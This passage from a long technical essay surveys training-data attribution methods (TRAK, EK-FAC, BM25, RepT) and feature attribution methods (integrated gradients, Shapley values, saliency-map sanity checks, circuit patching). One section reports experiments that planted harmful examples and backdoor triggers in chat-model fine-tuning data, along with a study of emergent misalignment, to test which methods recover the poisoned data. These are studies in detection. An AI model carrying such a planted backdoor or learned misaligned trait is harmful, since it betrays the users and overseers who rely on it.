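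On the function task with 50 facts, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one supporting document per fact to below 0.1 with 50 documents per fact. EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and every other gradient-based method stayed below 0.35. Adding irrelevant documents that copied the format of the question reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero. On the sorting task, no gradient-based method got above 0.32. BM25 did well throughout, while RepSim did poorly.

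The researchers admit that the test suits BM25 because each function name is a unique string and each sorting rule has its own vocabulary. But the gradient-based methods were given the same text and did not detect the connection.

The researchers then looked at the scores of individual tokens and found two causes. Only a few tokens in a document carry the fact, and averaging over the whole document drowns them out. In addition, the usual loss gives little weight to tokens that the model already predicts well. If $p$ is the probability of the correct token,

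$$\nabla L_{\text{usual}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

A model that has learned a fact thoroughly might give the key token a probability of 0.99, in which case the gradient of the usual loss is a hundredth of the gradient of the log-odds. Switching to the log-odds and averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. The simplest method, the dot product of two gradients, gained the most. With 50 documents per fact and distractors, its recall on the function task rose from 0.01 to 0.30 with the top tokens alone, to 0.35 with the log-odds alone, and to 1.00 with both.

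The factor $1-p$ is the uncertainty weight in TRAK's formula. It had raised the LDS on CIFAR-2, but here the researchers got better results by dropping it. Someone who tuned the formula on image classifiers using the LDS would have kept this term, which hides the evidence in a language model. So would someone who trusted the derivation that produced it. The researchers found the fault by varying one property of the data at a time and observing how the scores changed, which is close to the kind of controlled experiment Rahimi and Recht had asked for.

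On this task the curvature matrix made little difference once the loss and the averaging were right, since plain dot products and EK-FAC both reached nearly perfect recall. It mattered more in a second test, on an existing benchmark of real facts. There the researchers removed each method's top-ranked documents and retrained. At the largest number of removals, accuracy on the facts dropped by these amounts:

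| Method | Original version | With the new loss | With the new loss and top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 7% | not listed here | 23% |
| TRAK | 8% | 40% | not applicable |
| EK-FAC | 30% | not listed here | 46% |

A bigger drop means the method found documents the model depended on more. EK-FAC did best both before and after the repairs, and after them its effect was twice that of the plain dot product.

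### Retraining on controlled splits

Sindlinger and colleagues studied pretraining rather than fine-tuning. They trained GPT-2-style models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained each model again on the same text with one property filtered out. The property was either a grammatical construction, such as reflexive pronouns ("the boy hurt himself"), or a fact linking two named things, such as a country and its capital. They used only queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. The removed sentences plausibly mattered for these queries, so a good attribution method should rank them highly.

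The researchers measured how many of each method's top ten sentences had the property, ranking by the difference in score between a correct sentence and an incorrect one. The best influence methods reached 86 per cent for sentences such as "there are few cars", but at most 51 per cent for two other constructions and 30 per cent for reflexives. They reached at most 35 per cent on facts. BM25 scored 100 per cent on reflexives, which a search for the word "himself" will find. It matched the best influence method on one other construction and did worse everywhere else. The comparison is unfair to BM25 on facts, because the correct and incorrect sentences differ only in the answer, so it has only a single name to search for. When the researchers ranked by the correct sentence alone, BM25 improved substantially.

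Plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest influence method. K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, did best on grammar, and TrackStar, which uses a simpler estimate of the curvature, did best on facts. Using the curvature seems to help here too, but the models were small and the researchers trained each one only once.

### Finding data that causes bad behaviour

Li and colleagues planted a small number of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data of three chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The rate of harmful answers rose from between 0.5 and 11 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. For Llama 2, 99.6 per cent of RepT's top 100 examples were planted. The figure was 42.5 per cent for LESS, a gradient method, 11.3 per cent for TracIn and 5.6 per cent for influence functions. RepT also found almost every example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour, while no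 other method got more than about a tenth of its top 100 right. These results are impressive for a method without a derivation. But the researchers didn't test BM25, which might well find a repeated trigger phrase. They also judged the methods only on recovering the planted examples, and didn't retrain the models without those examples.

*Concept Influence* does include retraining. It studied models with emergent misalignment and looked for the training examples that influenced a direction in the model's internal activity corresponding to a trait such as "evil", rather than those that influenced one particular answer. It compared this method with ordinary influence functions and with a far simpler method, the vector filter, which scores each training example by how far the activity it produces in the model points in that direction. For 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds and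 influence functions took 1,161, excluding the time to estimate the curvature. At that rate, a million examples would take about 16 hours with the vector filter and 13 days with influence functions.

On the artificial datasets, the influence score for the trait worked best. The vector filter did well when the bad data resembled the test questions, but on a dataset of faulty maths solutions it sometimes failed entirely to identify the harmful examples. On a real set of conversations for training assistants, the vector filter worked best. Training on all the data raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5 per cent that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8.

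The researchers also showed that replacing two matrices in influence functions with the identity yields simple filters like this one. But a closely related filter was already in use when they published the derivation, so this is a small example of the order LeCun described, in which theory comes after invention.

### Related text or causes?

Defenders of influence functions can reply that BM25 finds text about the same subject as the query, which is not the same as finding what caused the answer. In their fact experiments, Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact, along with most sentences that mentioned either half if that half was uncommon. A good text search would return these same sentences, yet removing them lowered accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points in one model and 3.2 in the other.

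Those net figures combine losses and gains. The published percentages imply that the full models had learned about 113 and 660 of the tested facts, and that the filtered models lost 52 and 261 of them. But the filtered models also gained roughly 30 and 160 facts that the full ones had got wrong. The researchers attributed these gains to interference, since removing "Warsaw" from the text makes a model less likely to give it as a wrong answer to questions about other capitals. Each model was trained only once, so some of the losses and gains must also be due to chance. Removing the obviously relevant text therefore eliminated at most 40 to 46 per cent of the facts the full models had learned, and more than half survived. Some may have survived because the filter missed relevant sentences. A sentence can also help to teach a fact without being necessary, if the model could have learned that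 fact from other text.

This supports the reply for facts, but the reply applies to influence functions too. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66 per cent of K-FAC's top-ranked sentences mentioned only one half of the fact, and 19 per cent mentioned both halves. The model may have learned from those partial mentions, as some work on how models acquire facts suggests, but nobody in this study removed them separately to test this.

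Other evidence goes against the reply. In the planted-fact test, the documents BM25 retrieved were the only possible source of the answer. For reflexives, it retrieved the kind of sentence whose removal changed the model's behaviour. Word matching finds causes that share rare words with the query, as in the Jones Foods case, but it is of little use when a model picks up a general attitude from documents that share no wording with its answers.

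### Whether search found equal tools, and at what price

Methods developed without deep learning theory trace a distinctive phrase or name at least as well as methods derived from it, and they need almost no computation. Comparing internal activity gave the best result on real data when screening fine-tuning data for a known trait, and it took about a twentieth of the computing time. It is less dependable when the harmful examples don't resemble the harm, which is when investigators most need help.

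Datamodels can predict very well what a retrained model will do, without any derivation, but they took 300,000 training runs for a dataset of small images. TRAK does better with the same amount of compute. In a removal test on language models, the largest effects came from EK-FAC, a derived method, after experimenters had fixed its loss and its averaging. No theory-free method that uses little compute has yet matched these results.

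The reachability premise therefore holds for the narrower jobs and remains unproven for the general one. These rivals are also weaker evidence about how much effort a search takes than they seem, because hardly any of them came from working through a large space of candidates. People instead borrowed a simple idea from statistics, engineering or document retrieval and found that it worked. If the work behind the neural tangent kernel counts as part of the effort that produced TRAK, then decades of research on text search should count towards BM25 as well.

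## Integrated gradients and the Shapley-value axioms

Researchers can check a data attribution score, at some expense, by retraining the model without some of its training data and seeing what changes. Feature attribution, which scores the parts of a single input, is harder to check because people don't agree on what a correct score would predict. In 2017, three researchers at Google gave up looking for a good test and instead listed properties that an attribution method ought to have. They found a formula with those properties in the economics of cost sharing.

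### Sharing a bill

Suppose one department could rent a computer for 6, another could rent a smaller one for 4, and the two could share a machine for 8. Lloyd Shapley published a rule for splitting such a bill in 1953. Each department's share is the amount its arrival adds to the cost, averaged over every order in which the departments could join. If the first department joins first, it adds 6 and the second adds 2. If the second joins first, it adds 4 and the first adds 4. The first department therefore pays 5 and the second pays 3.

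In general, let $N$ be a set of $n$ players and $v(S)$ the cost of serving a group $S$. Player $i$ pays

$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big)$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. Only this rule has all four of these properties: the payments add up to the whole bill, a player who never adds cost pays nothing, players with identical effects pay the same, and each player's payment for two bills combined is the sum of their payments for each bill. Data Shapley uses the same rule to value training examples.

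In 1974, Robert Aumann and Shapley extended the rule from departments, which are either in or out, to quantities, such as a customer's demand for water or electricity. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, explain the connection by cutting each demand into many pieces and treating every piece as a separate player. When the pieces are tiny, nearly every random order of arrival raises all the demands at about the same relative pace, so together they grow along a straight line from zero. Each customer then pays their demand times the average marginal cost along that line.

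The demands could also grow along some other path, with each customer paying the cost added by growth in their own demand. Rules of this kind are called path methods. In 2004 the economist Eric Friedman proved that any linear rule that covers the whole cost and charges nothing to customers who add no cost must be a path method or an average of several, using only paths on which no demand ever falls. The theorem assumes that costs never fall as demand rises and that nobody pays a negative amount.

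### From costs to pixels

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, put a network's output $F$ in place of the cost and the features of an input $x$ in place of the demands. In place of zero demand they put a baseline $x'$, a reference input such as a black image. The integrated-gradients score of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

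To compute integrated gradients for a photograph, an engineer fades the picture in from black in steps and takes the gradient at each step. The engineer then averages the gradients and multiplies each pixel's average by that pixel's distance from black.

The function $f(x) = 1-\max(0,1-x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. Its gradient at an input of 2 is therefore 0. Along the line from a baseline of 0 to that input, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole rise in the output.

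With two features, the baseline matters. Let $f = x_1x_2$ and the input be (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), the points on the line are $(\alpha,\alpha)$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which averages ½ along the line, so $x_1$ scores ½ and, by symmetry, so does $x_2$. From a baseline of (1, 0), $x_1$ stays at 1, so it scores 0. The derivative with respect to $x_2$ is 1 along the whole line, so $x_2$ scores 1.

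### The axioms, and methods that break them

- *Sensitivity.* If the input differs from the baseline in one feature and the outputs differ too, that feature must get a non-zero score. The plain gradient breaks this rule in the first example above.
- *Implementation invariance.* Two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same scores, however they compute it. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass scores backwards through the layers, break this rule. So does Deep SHAP, which applies Shapley values one layer at a time. For $x_1x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, it gives ¼, ¼ and ½ if the network multiplies the first two features first, and ½, ¼ and ¼ if it starts with the last two.
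- *Completeness.* The scores must add up to $F(x)-F(x')$. A common shortcut, multiplying the gradient by the input, breaks this rule. For $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1) it gives 1 and 1, although the output rises by only 1 from a baseline of zeros.
- *Linearity.* The scores for a weighted sum of two models must be the same weighted sum of their separate scores. Gradient maps that show only the size of each derivative break this rule, since $x$ and $-x$ each score 1 while their sum, which is zero everywhere, scores 0.
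- *Symmetry.* If swapping two features never changes the output, and they have the same value in the input and the same value in the baseline, they must score the same. A path that raises $x_1$ all the way to 1 before it moves $x_2$ breaks this rule, because it gives 0 and 1 for $x_1x_2$.

There is also a dummy axiom, which requires a score of zero for any feature the model ignores.

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they distrusted the available experiments. In one standard test, researchers scramble the pixels that the method scores highest and see how far the network's output drops. But the network has never seen such scrambled images, so the output might drop for that reason alone. In another, they measure how much of the score falls inside a box drawn around the object. This counts against a method that correctly reports the network's use of the background, such as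 the leaves under a cabbage butterfly. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that no test they could think of could separate faults in the method from faults in the model or in the altered data.

### The uniqueness proof and its repairs

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues justified integrated gradients partly by arguing that no other method was suitable. By Friedman's theorem, only path methods satisfy the dummy axiom, linearity, completeness and implementation invariance, and among path methods, only the straight line preserves symmetry. They acknowledged that averages of several paths, including Shapley's, also qualified, but objected to the amount of computation required. Even one random order of the 10,000 pixels in a small image takes 10,000 calls to the network, while integrated gradients takes between 20 and 300.

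Both steps were wrong as stated. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, pointed out that a network's output, unlike a cost, can fall as a feature rises, so scores must be allowed to be negative. Friedman's theorem assumes they never are. Without that assumption, paths that double back also satisfy the axioms. For $x_1x_2$, one such path goes once around the square from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), returns to (0, 0), and then reaches (1, 1) through (1, 0). This gives $x_1$ a score of −1 and $x_2$ a score of 2. The scores add up to 1, as completeness requires, but $x_1$ gets a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output in the square.

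Lundstrom and colleagues ruled such paths out by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that no feature may score below zero if the output never falls on the way from the baseline to the input. The remaining methods all average over paths that never double back.

The second step fails because symmetry restricts only features that share the same values. In 2021 Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas showed that one can bend the path for other inputs without violating symmetry. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) closed this gap by requiring affine scale invariance, which means, for example, that switching a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit must not change its score. One can then rescale each feature that changes along the path so that it runs from 0 to 1, and symmetry forces the path to be straight.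 The paper also gave three other sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients, some adapted from results economists had proved about the Aumann–Shapley rule since the 1980s.

The defenders now have several correct uniqueness theorems, but how much these are worth depends on whether one accepts the axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi give one list of axioms for integrated gradients and another for Shapley's average over orders, and the lists differ in only one axiom. The list for integrated gradients includes proportionality, which requires the scores to be proportional to the features' values if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. The list for Shapley's average instead requires that raising a feature not lower its score if the output never falls as that feature increases.

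Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can disagree. Take the function that returns the smaller of $x_1$ and $x_2$, evaluated at (1, 3) with a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is smaller all along the path from the baseline. The Shapley value gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues called preferring either answer "somewhat subjective", and I don't see that the later theorems change this.

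### Several Shapley values for one model

Applying Shapley's rule to a model requires knowing what it would output if some features were absent, but most models need a value for every feature. Sundararajan and Najmi compare several ways to supply the missing values. Baseline Shapley takes them from a reference input, and a variant averages over many reference inputs drawn from a distribution. The conditional version, which underlies the popular method SHAP, averages the model's output over data that match the input on the features that are present.

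They show with a small example how much this choice matters. Nearly all the data are at (1, 1) or (1, 2), in equal numbers, with a very rare point at (5, 5). The model outputs the square of the second feature, so its output at the rare point is 25, compared with an average of about 2.5. Fixing either feature at 5 leaves only the rare point, so whichever feature comes first in the order gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders, the conditional version gives each feature about 11.25, although the model never uses the first one, while Baseline Shapley gives the first feature zero.

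The same thing happened when Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten measurements, but the conditional version gave non-zero scores to the other seven. An auditor who relied on those scores to check whether a lender's model used a forbidden feature could wrongly accuse the lender. Shapley's theorem holds for whichever set function $v$ the analyst chooses, but it doesn't help with choosing $v$.

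A more basic disagreement is over what an explanation should report. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) compares Shapley values with minimal sufficient subsets, the smallest sets of features that are enough to produce the prediction. It finds the two can differ even for a trivial model and treats both as valid. Shapley values average a feature's importance over a neighbourhood of inputs, while a sufficient subset applies to a single input.

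### Choosing a baseline

Integrated gradients also requires the user to choose a baseline. The factor $(x_i-x'_i)$ is zero wherever the input equals the baseline, so with a black baseline, black pixels receive no credit, even if the network recognizes a blackbird by its black plumage.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline input that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. For images, both a black image and random noise qualify. They favoured black partly because it might give cleaner pictures of edges, a judgement about how the result looks. For text they used a vector of zeros, which matches no real word, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

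Researchers have also averaged the scores from a black and a white baseline, or used training, blurred or noisy images as baselines. Some have replaced the straight line with a path that avoids noisy gradients or gradually removes blur from the image. These changes can make the maps look better, but none of the axioms specifies which baseline to use.

Sundararajan and Najmi defend this freedom as useful. Someone refused a loan may want an explanation in terms of things they can change. If the baseline matches the applicant's age, age gets no credit, and the scores cover only the remaining differences. This is a good defense when the person has a particular comparison in mind, but a doctor looking at a scan may have none. Sundararajan and Najmi accept that sometimes no baseline is clearly better than another, and they suggest averaging over many in such cases.

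### When the scores are no better than guessing

Users often infer from a feature's positive score that raising the feature would raise the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this inference can be no better than random guessing for complete and linear methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP.

They treat the question as a hypothesis test. A user sees only the scores and has to decide between two descriptions of the model near the input, for example that the output rises with a feature or that it falls. The theorem covers any rule the user might follow. In the worst case over the models that fit each description,

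$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the chance of deciding correctly when the first description holds, and sensitivity is the chance of deciding correctly when the second holds. Tossing a coin makes both ½, so the user can't be sure of doing better than a coin toss.

With one feature, completeness makes the score equal to the change in output from the baseline, so the score doesn't show whether the output is rising, falling or flat at the input. For example, three different functions all score 1 when the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The function $x/2$ is rising at the input. A function that climbs from 0 to 2 at $x=1$ and then comes down to 1 at $x=2$ is falling there. The function $1-\max(0,1-x)$ is flat there. Sundararajan and colleagues had used this last function to show that the gradient fails, but the gradient's answer of zero is correct if the question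 is whether a small change to the input would affect the output.

The theorem assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question and that the class of models is rich enough to vary freely outside that neighbourhood. Neural networks of reasonable size are rich enough, but linear models aren't, and the scores work for linear models. Requiring a guarantee to hold even for the worst model is strict, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a simple family of polynomials with one random coefficient, the sign of the score is wrong at least a quarter of the time.

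They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. One task was to decide whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and another was to find the features to which the output was unusually sensitive. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. For integrated gradients, a baseline of zeros generally did worse than one that set every feature to its minimum. On the tabular datasets, gradients and two other local methods were sometimes much better than chance. No method worked on the images, perhaps because a single pixel hardly affects the output.

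A defender can answer that integrated gradients divides up the difference from a baseline and was never meant to predict the effect of a small change. I think this is right about the mathematics, but it defends the formula by giving up many of its uses. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials which inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain entry criteria had no effect on the measured benefit. The theorem rules out inferring effects from Shapley values in this way.

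A better defence is that the scores have led people to real faults. In a network that predicted the activity of molecules, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms got identical scores despite having different neighbours. They traced this to an error in the architecture, which did not combine the features of atoms and bonds properly. In a model that classified questions, they found that the name "charles" triggered the prediction of a yes-or-no answer. The scores only had to suggest where to look, because the researchers could confirm the first fault by examining the network, and anyone could test the second by changing the name.

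*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Equally good models can rely on different members of a correlated pair, so a ranking that is faithful to each model may change after retraining. The result applies to any ranking method, including one found by trial and error.

### What the theory supplied

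The formula is derived, and so is the straight path if one accepts the repaired axioms. The number of steps is a numerical setting that engineers choose by checking completeness, adding steps until the scores sum to roughly the right total. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 steps to get within 5 per cent of that total, and used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Engineers choose the baseline by judgement, and people added smoothing, which averages the scores over noisy copies of the input, because the maps looked noisy. The tuning premise is therefore true of a small part of the method, but that part has a large effect. Changing the baseline alone moved the scores for $x_1x_2$ from ½ and ½ to 0 and 1.

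Someone without the axioms could probably have found the formula. Gradients were already in use, and averaging them over dimmed copies of an image is simple to try. SmoothGrad, published the same year, averages gradients over noisy copies. Trial and error could more plausibly have found this formula than the one for influence functions, which would have required someone to think of using an inverse Hessian.

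A searcher who found the formula by trial and error might not have known to keep it. The axioms were meant to replace a test, and they did eliminate some methods with obvious defects. But they also favoured complete methods for tasks at which the gradient is sometimes better. Bilodeau and colleagues showed this by fixing a task and checking the answers against the model itself, which needs no retraining. They also calculated how many evaluations it would take to query the model directly instead of using attribution. To detect whether a 5 per cent change in ten features can move the output by more than 1 per cent, about 20,000 evaluations give no false alarms and catch over 90 per cent of cases, provided the output never changes faster than the features do. By the same calculation, a single feature needs only five. A searcher can therefore recognise a good method without theory once someone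 has said what the explanation is for, a question the axioms had allowed people to put off.

The original mathematics added almost nothing to the work of the theoretical route, because Shapley, Aumann and Friedman had developed it for economics and the Google researchers only had to read it. The repairs of 2021 to 2023 took more theoretical work, but they changed only the justification for the formula. Since theory and trial and error could each reach the formula with little effort, neither could have saved much effort over the other.

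## Saliency maps found by trial and error, and the tests that judged them

Most feature attribution methods for images began without axioms. A researcher noticed something about how networks behave, wrote a rule to exploit it, and looked at the resulting saliency map, a picture in which brighter pixels have higher scores. Integrated gradients therefore had competitors found by trial and error, and researchers soon tested it against them.

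### The rules and the observations behind them

Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, who introduced occlusion in 2013, wanted to know whether a network recognized an object or only its surroundings. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded how far the probability of the correct class fell at each position. The method is easy to understand, but it requires running the network separately for every position.

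In the same year, Karen Simonyan and colleagues made a saliency map with a single backward pass. They took the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel and displayed its size. This gradient is a network's nearest equivalent to the coefficients of a linear model, which show how much each feature matters. The maps were brighter around the object but full of scattered specks.

Guided backpropagation (2014) alters the gradient as it passes backward through the network. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. At each of these units, the method sets negative gradients to zero so that the map shows only what increases activity. The maps are often very sharp.

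Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP (2015), distributes the output score backwards through the layers. If a unit has a score of 2, and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its activity, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. The inventors wanted the scores in every layer to add up to the output, so LRP had a form of completeness before integrated gradients existed. Grégoire Montavon and colleagues derived some of the rules from Taylor expansions later, in 2017. Marco Ancona and colleagues then showed that, in a ReLU network without constant terms, one common version of LRP equals the gradient times the input.

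Grad-CAM (2016) uses the last convolutional layer of an image network, where units respond to whole parts of objects but still preserve their rough location. It averages the gradient of the class score over each of the layer's feature maps, sums the maps weighted by these averages, and keeps only the positive values. The result is a blurry heatmap over the object.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, investigated the specks in gradient maps. They moved an image along a path so short that a person couldn't tell its two ends apart, and found that the derivative for a single pixel swung sharply along the way. Their remedy was to average the maps $M$ of $n$ noisy copies of the image $x$:

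$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M(x+\epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

*SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* (2017) averaged the saliency maps of many noisy copies of an image. The team chose the noise level, 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, by looking at the maps, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. Seven years later, *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) proposed a theoretical framework to explain why adding noise to the input removes noise from the map.

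### Randomizing the network

Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth to test against, so they inspected 200 images and judged their maps more coherent than those of integrated gradients. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that such visual judgements can be badly wrong.

The first test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" requires no training. It replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back toward the input, and compares each new map with the original. If the map stays the same, it can't help anyone find faults in what the network has learned. The second test trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorized more than 95 per cent of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

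Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's map by the one from guided backpropagation. The maps from the two failed methods hardly changed when the researchers randomized the network's weights, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no network. Someone choosing a method for its sharp pictures might well have picked guided backpropagation.

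The result for integrated gradients was mixed. In a network trained on ImageNet photographs, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers, but the signed scores lost their rank correlation with the original scores almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline survives because integrated gradients multiplies each averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, the bright shapes in the photograph show through even if the gradients are meaningless. The completeness axiom requires that multiplication, so satisfying the axiom helped make a meaningless map look plausible here.

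A later experiment weakens the case against guided backpropagation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects and trained models to classify one or the other, so a good map should highlight only the object being classified. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version of the test. When a photograph contains only one object, trained and untrained networks may both produce maps that highlight it, so similarity between the maps is hard to interpret. The randomization test can therefore reject a method that would work on other data.

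### Removing pixels and retraining

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Sara Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels of every image with the saliency method they were testing and removed the highest-ranked fraction. They then trained a new network on the altered images, so that missing pixels would not be unfamiliar to it. If its accuracy falls, the removed pixels carried information that the new network couldn't get from the remaining pixels. They repeated the training five times for each method and each level of removal.

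They first checked the procedure on artificial data where they knew which features were useful. When they removed the useless features first, accuracy held until 75 per cent of the features were gone and the useful ones began to disappear. One weakness they noted is that if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone.

On real images, Hooker and colleagues found that many popular methods ranked pixels no better than chance. Later groups repeated the test on CIFAR-10, where retraining takes less compute. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal, with three repetitions, for a total of 120 training runs. Integrated gradients did poorly although it satisfies its axioms, which the paper cited as a reason to have benchmarks. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation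 by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), 70 per cent of the pixels, as ranked by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, could be removed before the network's accuracy fell. Grad-CAM was among the best methods in both studies.

Some of Grad-CAM's advantage probably comes from the test itself. The 2021 paper's method caught up with Grad-CAM once the researchers smoothed its maps, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in this test and in a successor called ROAD. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so removing the pixels highlighted by a speckled map leaves enough nearby for the new network to use, while removing those highlighted by a blurry map takes out a whole patch. The test can't show that integrated gradients found the wrong pixels, but it also doesn't support the claim that the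 method found the right ones.

### Small changes to the image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 photographs that a network classified correctly and randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8. For each of the three methods tested (plain gradients, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients), fewer than 300 of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. Two random sets of 1,000 pixels from a 50,000-pixel image would share about 20, so the maps kept some of their content, but not much.

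Changes designed to mislead distorted the maps more. In one example, the highlighted area moved from a truck to a cloud above it, while the network still classified the image as "trailer truck". Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack, though still vulnerable. The researchers also attacked influence functions, using changes of the same size to the test image. On average, only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five.

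Ghorbani and colleagues attributed their result to the network rather than the methods. If the gradient differs between two nearly identical images, an accurate map of it must differ too. Their result is therefore a good reason not to trust a single map, but it does little to help choose between rules.

### From pixels to circuits

These experiments used image classifiers that are now old. Researchers who study language models often look for a circuit, a small set of internal components and connections that is enough to produce a given behaviour. They can also test components more directly than anyone could test pixels.

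Take the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In activation patching, researchers run the model again on a prompt with different names, copy the activity of one component from that run into the first, and measure how far the preference for "Mary" falls. They need a separate run for every connection they test. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together, from two forward passes and one backward pass:

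$$\Delta m \approx (a'-a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is the component's activity on the original prompt, $a'$ is its activity on the altered one, and $m$ is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. This is again a gradient times a distance from a baseline. The axioms did not specify which baseline to use, but here it is the altered prompt, which follows from the researcher's question.

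A single pass is inaccurate when the model's response is strongly curved. The integrated-gradients variant averages the gradient over several points, usually five, between the two runs. One version interpolates the inputs, and a slower one interpolates each layer's activity in turn.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared these methods on four language models. They kept the circuit that a method had chosen, replaced the activity of everything else with its activity on the altered prompt, and measured

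$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{empty circuit})}{m(\text{full model})-m(\text{empty circuit})}$$

If the margin in favor of the right answer is 4 for the full model, 0 for the empty circuit and 3 for the chosen circuit, then $f$ is 0.75. They repeated this for circuits of many sizes and computed two scores. The distance score averages the gap between $f$ and 1. The performance score averages $f$ itself, which can exceed 1 if a circuit leaves out components that reduce the margin.

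Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, give both scores for eleven combinations of model and task. These are the averages:

| Method | Distance (lower is better) | Performance (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.72 | not reported |
| Attribution patching | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.07 | 1.56 |
| Integrated gradients over activity | 0.09 | 1.30 |

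Averaging over inputs barely affected the distance score, which was better than plain attribution patching's in four combinations, worse in three and equal in four. But the performance score was higher in all eleven. Mueller and colleagues recommend the performance score for finding the components that promote a behaviour, and the distance score for explaining the whole mechanism. Path averaging is therefore worth the extra computation, at least for finding those components.

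The benchmark also included a method close to pure search. It uses gradient descent to learn which connections it can switch off without changing the model's behaviour. In the three combinations where it was practical, its distance scores were 0.03, 0.03 and 0.20, compared with 0.03, 0.02 and 0.08 for integrated gradients over inputs. It needed too much memory for the larger models.

Exact activation patching sometimes did surprisingly badly. On the Mary-and-John task, where lower scores are better, it scored 0.02 for GPT-2 but 0.49 for Qwen 2.5. Integrated gradients scored 0.02 for Qwen 2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran exact patching on too few examples because it is slow, and that testing connections one at a time misses their joint effects. Someone who graded methods by their agreement with exact patching could therefore have rejected a better one.

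Three teams improved on these scores in the 2025 shared task, a public competition on the same benchmark. They started from integrated gradients, among other methods, and improved it by trial and error, mostly with practical adjustments. One team averaged the scores of three attribution-patching variants with those of a learned mask, which raised GPT-2's performance score on the Mary-and-John task from 1.85 to 2.43. Another recomputed the scores on resampled data and dropped connections whose scores kept changing sign.

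### The return of a heuristic

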